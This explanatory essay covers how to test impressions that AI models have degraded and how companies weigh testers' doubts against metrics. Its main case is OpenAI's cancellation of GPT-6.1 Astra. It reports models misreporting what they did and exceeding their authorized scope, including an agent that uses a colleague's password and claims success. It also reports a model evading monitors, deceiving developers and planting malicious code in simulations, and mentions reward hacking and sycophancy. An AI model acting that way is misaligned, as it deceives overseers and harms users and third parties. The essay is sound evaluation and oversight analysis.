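Forums make the reports look more consistent than they are. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person says Codex keeps hanging, another says it has become almost unusable for even the smallest tasks, and a third objects to its ethical restrictions. Others reply "me too" or are glad not to be the only one. These complaints could come from several unrelated problems, or from none, but a reader who counts the posts may take them as evidence of a single fault.

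People can misjudge how their work went even when they have just finished it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Afterward, the programmers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it.

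The slowdown in the first trial is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from that trial were taking an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the result was too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown. The true benefit was probably larger, because many participants had kept tasks out of the study that they did not want to do without AI. The first trial still shows how unreliable a general impression can be. A programmer who says a model has been worse this month is also judging many experiences from memory, with no record of how the same work would have gone otherwise.

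None of these explanations proves that a particular complaint is wrong. In August 2025, some Claude users dismissed complaints that Anthropic later traced to server faults.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to settle a similar question about professionals. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular patterns that predict what will happen, and the expert has had a chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

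Expert model testers partly meet the first condition. A model that flatters people does so in many conversations, so someone who has talked to dozens of models can learn to recognize the flattery. But a server fault that affects one request in a hundred produces no such pattern in a short session.

The lack of quick feedback is a bigger problem. A nurse who suspects that a newborn has an infection soon gets a test result, but a tester who says that a model feels off must wait until after the release to find out whether users agree, and may never find out if the company holds the model back. Testers also get few chances to learn. OpenAI made only about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and each changed many things at once, so even a bad outcome might not show which of a tester's worries were justified.

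Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. Testers are probably better at describing a model than at predicting what its release will do. A tester who says that the new version gives more praise is reporting something visible in every session, but has had far less practice at judging how millions of people will react to the praise.

Psychologists have also compared expert predictions with simple statistical rules. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. In a 2000 review of 136 studies, Grove and colleagues found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and that experts were clearly better in only a small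 minority of cases. One reason is that a rule gives each piece of information the same weight every time, while a person may weigh it differently from day to day.

A rule can use only the information put into it. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the movies this week. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April 2025. None of the company's scores measured sycophancy, so no rule for combining them could have accounted for it.

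But a user's complaint that a model "feels off" is not an obvious fact like a broken leg. People who are allowed to overrule a formula in special cases tend to see too many of them. It is safer to have testers look for what the metrics don't cover, and then measure whatever they find.

### How to test an impression

The most direct test is a blind comparison with the old version. Another person, or a short script, runs the same prompts on both versions, removes the labels and shuffles each pair of answers. The tester then says which answer in each pair is worse.

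A tester who is only guessing has a 50% chance of picking the new version as worse in each pair, and would do so in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. But a score below 15 proves little. If the new version really is worse in 70% of pairs, a tester who always spots the worse answer will reach 15 only 42% of the time. With 50 pairs, the equivalent threshold is 32, and the same tester will reach it 86% of the time.

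Some of the pairs shown to testers should contain two answers from the same version. Jerry Kaplan calls this kind of check a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, and uses it to measure how much two samples from an unchanged model appear to differ. If a human tester can answer "no difference", the test also measures how often that person sees a decline when the model hasn't changed.

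Blinding can fail if the new version has an obvious habit, such as ending every reply with an offer of help. A tester who already dislikes the new version may recognize it and rate it lower on everything. To reduce this bias, evaluators can ask about a specific quality, such as whether the answer left anything out, or recruit people who have never used either version.

Checking these complaints requires access to the old version, which companies often withdraw. After the complaints of summer 2023, OpenAI kept the March version of GPT-4 available to developers until at least the following summer, but users of chat products can seldom choose an older version.

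Users can instead save prompts while a model is working well, along with its answers, the date and the settings, and rerun them when it seems worse. The saved answers are needed because people remember old models imperfectly. Each prompt should be run several times, both when it is saved and when it is retested, because a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. Kaplan notes that when Chen and his co-authors repeated questions to the same version of a model, its answers differed 2.8% to 7.0% of the time.

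Including different kinds of questions also helps, as the dispute over prime numbers showed. Rewording a question does not make it a different kind, so Kaplan counted six versions of each of 30 questions as only 30 independent pieces of evidence.

Saved prompts must be run at the same settings as in normal use. Kaplan trained a model on increasing amounts of harmful medical advice and then asked it about other subjects. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Someone who uses a model with little or no reasoning could therefore see a decline that doesn't appear when saved prompts are run with more reasoning.

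A company can also count independent reports of the same symptom. Suppose it usually receives three reports a week of answers that switch languages. If the reports are independent, ten or more will arrive by chance in only about 0.1% of weeks. A company that tracks 50 such symptoms should still expect a false alarm in about 5% of weeks. It also has to allow for growth in the number of users.

The calculation fails if one popular post prompts the other nine people to write. Reports made before a symptom became widely known are therefore better evidence than later ones, as are reports with details the popular post did not mention. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. If ten strangers describe the same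 symptom and their requests all went to the same group of servers, the company has a good idea where to look, even if none of the ten can say what went wrong.

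## How companies weigh testers' doubts against good numbers

A company with an update ready to launch often has to decide what to do before anyone can find out whether a tester's impression is right. It can pay for a delay, or release the update and risk harming users.

### The decision as a calculation

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of a company's updates contain a serious regression. The metrics look good for 80% of these bad updates and for 95% of the others. Testers object to 60% of the bad updates and 15% of the others. Suppose also that testers object to bad updates equally often whether or not the metrics look good, and that the same is true of the other updates.

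Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are bad. The metrics look good for 40 of those, and testers object to 24 of the 40. Among the 950 sound updates, about 135 have good metrics and objecting testers. The chance that an update with good metrics and objecting testers is bad is therefore

(0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 15%.

The testers' verdict changes the estimated chance of a serious regression more than good metrics do. Good metrics alone lower it only from 5% to 4.2%, because bad updates get them nearly as often as sound ones. Testers object to bad updates four times as often as to sound ones, so an objection raises the chance to 15%. If they don't object, it falls to 2%.

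The update is still probably fine, so the decision depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of a serious regression, d the chance that a delay would reveal it, H the harm that the company would then avoid, and C the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × d × H > C.

If there is a 15% chance that the testers have noticed a real fault, and a delay would always reveal it, waiting is justified only if the harm would be more than 6.6 times the cost of waiting. If a delay would reveal the fault only half the time, the harm has to be more than 13 times the cost. A company could reasonably ignore the testers if the worst outcome were an irritating verbal habit, and wait if the model might encourage people to stop taking their medication. But when a tester says only that a model feels off, the company can't tell which kind of problem the tester has noticed.

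If the metrics have a blind spot and look good for 95% of bad updates too, the chance of a regression is 17%, the same as with no metrics. If the fault is flattery and users like it, the metrics might look good for 99% of bad updates, and good results would then slightly raise the chance of a regression. Metrics that looked good for only 20% of bad updates would lower the chance to 4% despite the objection.

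Adding metrics does not help if they all miss the same regressions. A company that treats ten good results as independent would calculate a 3.6% chance of a serious regression. If all ten metrics always rise and fall together, they provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still 15%.

The testers' record matters just as much. If they object to half of all sound updates instead of 15%, an objection doesn't change the 5% chance of a regression. A company that doesn't record objections and outcomes can't know how reliable its testers are.

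### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The following week, it promised to explicitly approve model behavior before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good.

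The commitment made testers' impressions a formal part of the decision but did not specify how strong they had to be, so it is unclear whether one uneasy tester, or even a whole team, would be enough. The table compares the main promises with the public evidence.

| Promise in May 2025 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Behavior problems can block a launch | OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 |
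| Qualitative signals can be enough to block one | No publicly known case |
| Some launches will have an opt-in "alpha" test for interested users | Staff at Every used GPT-5.6 Sol for a month before release, but early access for a reviewer is not an opt-in test |
| Spot checks will count for more in final decisions | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Offline evaluations and A/B tests will improve | OpenAI measured sycophancy in both for GPT-5 |
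| Even small updates will come with known limitations | OpenAI disclosed a weakness in GPT-6 Astra, but that was a major launch |

The clearest progress has been in measurement. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 a model had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people want from it, before the company's own staff could use it. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

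OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in *monitorability*, which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehavior, for example by reading the model's written reasoning. The new model had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests where researchers told it to evade monitoring, it succeeded. OpenAI noted that most of this evidence came from such adversarial tests and that the model was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. Someone still had to decide whether the gain outweighed the loss, because no single score could determine that.

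The overview has seven main points, none of them about tone or personality. It mentions human red-teaming but not vibe checks. Because it summarizes safety work, the omission does not show that OpenAI stopped doing vibe checks.

Two later OpenAI documents have a similar emphasis. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. An experienced designer's unscripted conversation with a model does not clearly fit any of the three, although monitoring of staff use could catch some of the same problems.

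OpenAI's clearest written rules about who makes decisions concern severe risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks as US and European laws define them. A complaint that a chatbot has become too eager to please would usually fall outside both documents.

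Some evidence suggests that the board committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had often asked for more information before a final review. His testimony makes it more credible that someone at OpenAI can stop a launch. However, he does not say in the quoted passage what prompted either request, so it is not evidence about testers' impressions.

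In a closer internal case, OpenAI paused its model designed for long tasks after employees ran into failures that its evaluations had missed. That is a good way to treat informal evidence, but the employees had seen specific errors, which are much easier to act on than a feeling about the model's tone.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, was the first report of the decision. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

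Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem one of "scope authorization".

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), called the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. The difference is partly one of wording, because OpenAI planned to keep the underlying base model and build later versions on it, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

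It is less clear who or what persuaded OpenAI. Zeff and Beaumont write that researchers had raised concerns, which could mean that people used the model and disliked what they saw. But Zeff also reports that the model did poorly on alignment tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name. None of these reports describes a hands-on impression, or a tester who objected while the alignment scores looked good.

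Scores therefore contributed to the decision, and impressions may have too. The researchers may have noticed the behavior before measuring it, or the measurements may have prompted their concern. Either way, the case does not show whether OpenAI would keep its promise to block a launch on qualitative signals alone.

In May 2025, OpenAI did not usually treat a poor result on its deception evaluations as grounds for stopping a launch. Sixteen months later, a decline in honesty helped stop one. This shows that some measurements that had once been advisory could now help block a launch.

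The good numbers in this case measured capability. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Jain describing the conflict to the Journal as a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". Suppose someone asks an agent to update a website, but the password they gave it no longer works. A lazy model gives up, while an overly persistent one finds a colleague's password in an old file, uses it, and reports that everything went smoothly. A benchmark that checks only whether the website changed would give the persistent model full marks.

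Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the reports do not say what the bar was. OpenAI could have compared the model with a fixed standard or with the previous version, and that choice can change the decision. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol gets 100 flags on a set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra gets 50 and GPT-6.1 gets 70. A fixed limit of 80 would allow GPT-6.1 to be released. A rule against any regression would block it, even though it gets fewer flags than a model OpenAI was selling a few months earlier. Such a rule protects each improvement, but it also makes it harder to release a successor to an unusually good model.

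Even a blocking test can miss things. Jackson points out that on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which the already released GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. OpenAI had found the same model to be an improvement when it simulated its employees' coding tasks. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse when it has a chance to attack. The institute noted that the model often seemed aware of being in a simulation, which makes its behavior there harder to interpret.

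OpenAI has since agreed to let Transluce, an outside research organization, study how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices.

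### Who pays for a delay

The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for developers, and Jackson reports that some users promised in response to switch to Anthropic's models. The company bears most of that loss, but if an agent damages someone else's system, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the release. A company that counts all of C but only part of H in the calculation above will release too many doubtful updates, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

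Jackson concludes that governments should assess such models, because rivals may have even less reason to wait. That would help with the missing part of H, at least for serious dangers, but it would help less with a chatbot's personality. A regulator needs grounds it can defend, and it could dismiss "some testers thought it felt slightly off" even more easily than the company could.

September 2026 was also an unusual month for OpenAI. Beaumont reports that the company had already paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another incident would have been exceptionally damaging. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a more capable model for one that behaves better, but it is weak evidence of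 what it would do under less pressure, or about a fault that was merely unpleasant.

### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic responded to its own failures mostly with better measurement and slower releases. After the server faults of 2025, it promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the live service. After Claude Code's decline in 2026, it promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt and to have more employees use the public build. It also promised that any change that might make Claude less capable in exchange for another benefit would go through a *soak period*, running for some time before wider release, and then roll out gradually.

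These remedies suit some of the faults better than others. Broader evaluations found the harm from the length limit in Claude Code's prompt, but only after release. The reasoning fault began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a one-hour soak period could not have revealed it, while one of several days would have given it time to appear. Anthropic had already measured the loss from cutting reasoning effort, so more tests would not have prevented that change. Trying it on a few customers first would have been more useful.

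During a gradual rollout, the company also has to record which version each complaint is about and compare complaint rates between the two groups. If 5% of users have the new version and it makes them complain 50% more often, total complaints rise by only 2.5%, which looks like ordinary variation.

Anthropic did not promise to give testers' doubts any particular weight. This makes sense because its postmortems describe no expert who warned against the changes before release. When testers have no warning to offer, giving them a veto would not help, and the company needs to improve its tests or have more people try the product.

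Anthropic has used its employees' opinions as formal evidence about a model's abilities. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its automated tests of AI research skill were *saturated*, meaning that the model scored too high for the tests to rule out a dangerous level of ability. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of employees instead. None of the 16 participants believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

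A survey improves on a general feeling in a meeting because everyone answers the same question and the answers go on record. But 16 people are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of all such employees holding the opposite view. They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and colleagues who talk to one another do not form independent opinions.

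The survey was about whether the model was too capable, but the same format could work for vibe checks of whether a model has become worse to use. Before anyone sees the A/B results, each tester could separately say whether the new version is worse than the current one, in what way, and how confident they are. After a few launches, the company would begin to learn how much weight to give testers' objections.

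### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about how other large developers settle such conflicts. Meta treats an unusually high reward-model win rate as a warning, which is a useful step, but this rule checks one measurement against others and gives human testers no special authority.

Google did not document the formatting changes that Kempf and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Those changes may have been deliberate and harmless, but customers had to discover them for themselves. When xAI explained Grok's bad behavior in July 2025, it did not say how it decides whether an update is ready.

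These companies may listen to their testers even if they haven't published anything about it. OpenAI described its own vibe checks in detail only after a public failure, and without that failure outsiders might know just as little about its process.

### Should testers have a veto?

The simplest way to make a company listen to its testers is to let them stop a launch. At the hypothetical rates used earlier, out of every 1,000 updates, a veto would block 30 of the 50 bad ones and about 142 sound ones, which is nearly five unnecessary delays for each useful one.

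Whether this is too many depends on how often the company releases updates. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so a veto with these rates would have caused roughly one delay a year. Claude Code went through about 15 version numbers in ten days in the spring of 2026. The same veto would have stopped two or three of them, and programmers would have waited longer for fixes as well as new features. A veto is therefore easier to justify for a new model than for each change to a harness.

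A more basic objection is that testers' impressions are subjective and often mistaken. A company can ask a tester who has doubts to write down the reasons and attach a few conversations. It should not insist on a precise diagnosis, since the doubts about GPT-4o were valuable before anyone had stated them precisely. The examples matter more than the explanation because others can rerun them.

Written objections also make it harder to misuse a veto. A designer might object to a tone mainly because another team chose it, and a manager who wants a quick launch might pick testers who seldom complain. If the company dates the objections and later compares them with users' reports, both habits will eventually show. Dated objections would also have settled the dispute over whether OpenAI's testers had warned about sycophancy or only about tone.

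A company could test a tester's doubt in a few hours instead of arguing about whose judgment to trust. Suppose an update has good metrics but a tester objects to it, which puts the chance of a serious regression at 15%. The company then runs a blind comparison on 50 pairs of answers. If a bad update is worse in 70% of pairs and the tester always spots the worse answer, the comparison confirms the doubt 86% of the time. If there is no difference, it does so about 3% of the time. A confirmed doubt raises the chance of a serious regression to about 82%, and an unconfirmed one lowers it to 2.5%.

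Those figures are somewhat too favorable. Testers may correctly notice a harmless difference, such as a new way of formatting lists, and the comparison would then confirm their doubt about a sound update, so someone still has to decide whether the difference matters. Comparing 50 short answers would also miss a fault that appears only after an hour of conversation.

A deadline keeps the investigation from delaying the update indefinitely, but the company has to decide beforehand what happens if time runs out without a clear answer. If it releases the update by default, managers who want to launch only have to wait, and if it holds the update back, the testers have a veto after all. It can sensibly choose between the two based on how much harm the suspected problem could do. If testers suspect that the model encourages delusions, the company could block the launch until someone has checked,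 while a complaint about wordiness could delay it by three days at most.

The company can also reduce the risk by making the release easy to reverse. The April 2025 update was live for all ChatGPT users for about four days. Giving it to 1% of them for a week would have cut exposure by a factor of about 57. But a small release helps only if people look for the suspected fault. OpenAI had already tried that update on a small group in an A/B test, and took the good results as a reason to go ahead.

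Some consequences remain after a company withdraws a model. A person who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice may already be ill, and an agent that went beyond its instructions may have deleted files or sent messages in its user's name. As companies give models more freedom to act, they can rely less on reversing a bad release, so resolving testers' doubts beforehand becomes more important. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the GPT-6.1 cancellation, applies similar reasoning earlier, during training. It argues that developers should have to set out structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, though it calls full *safety cases*, comprehensive evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star".
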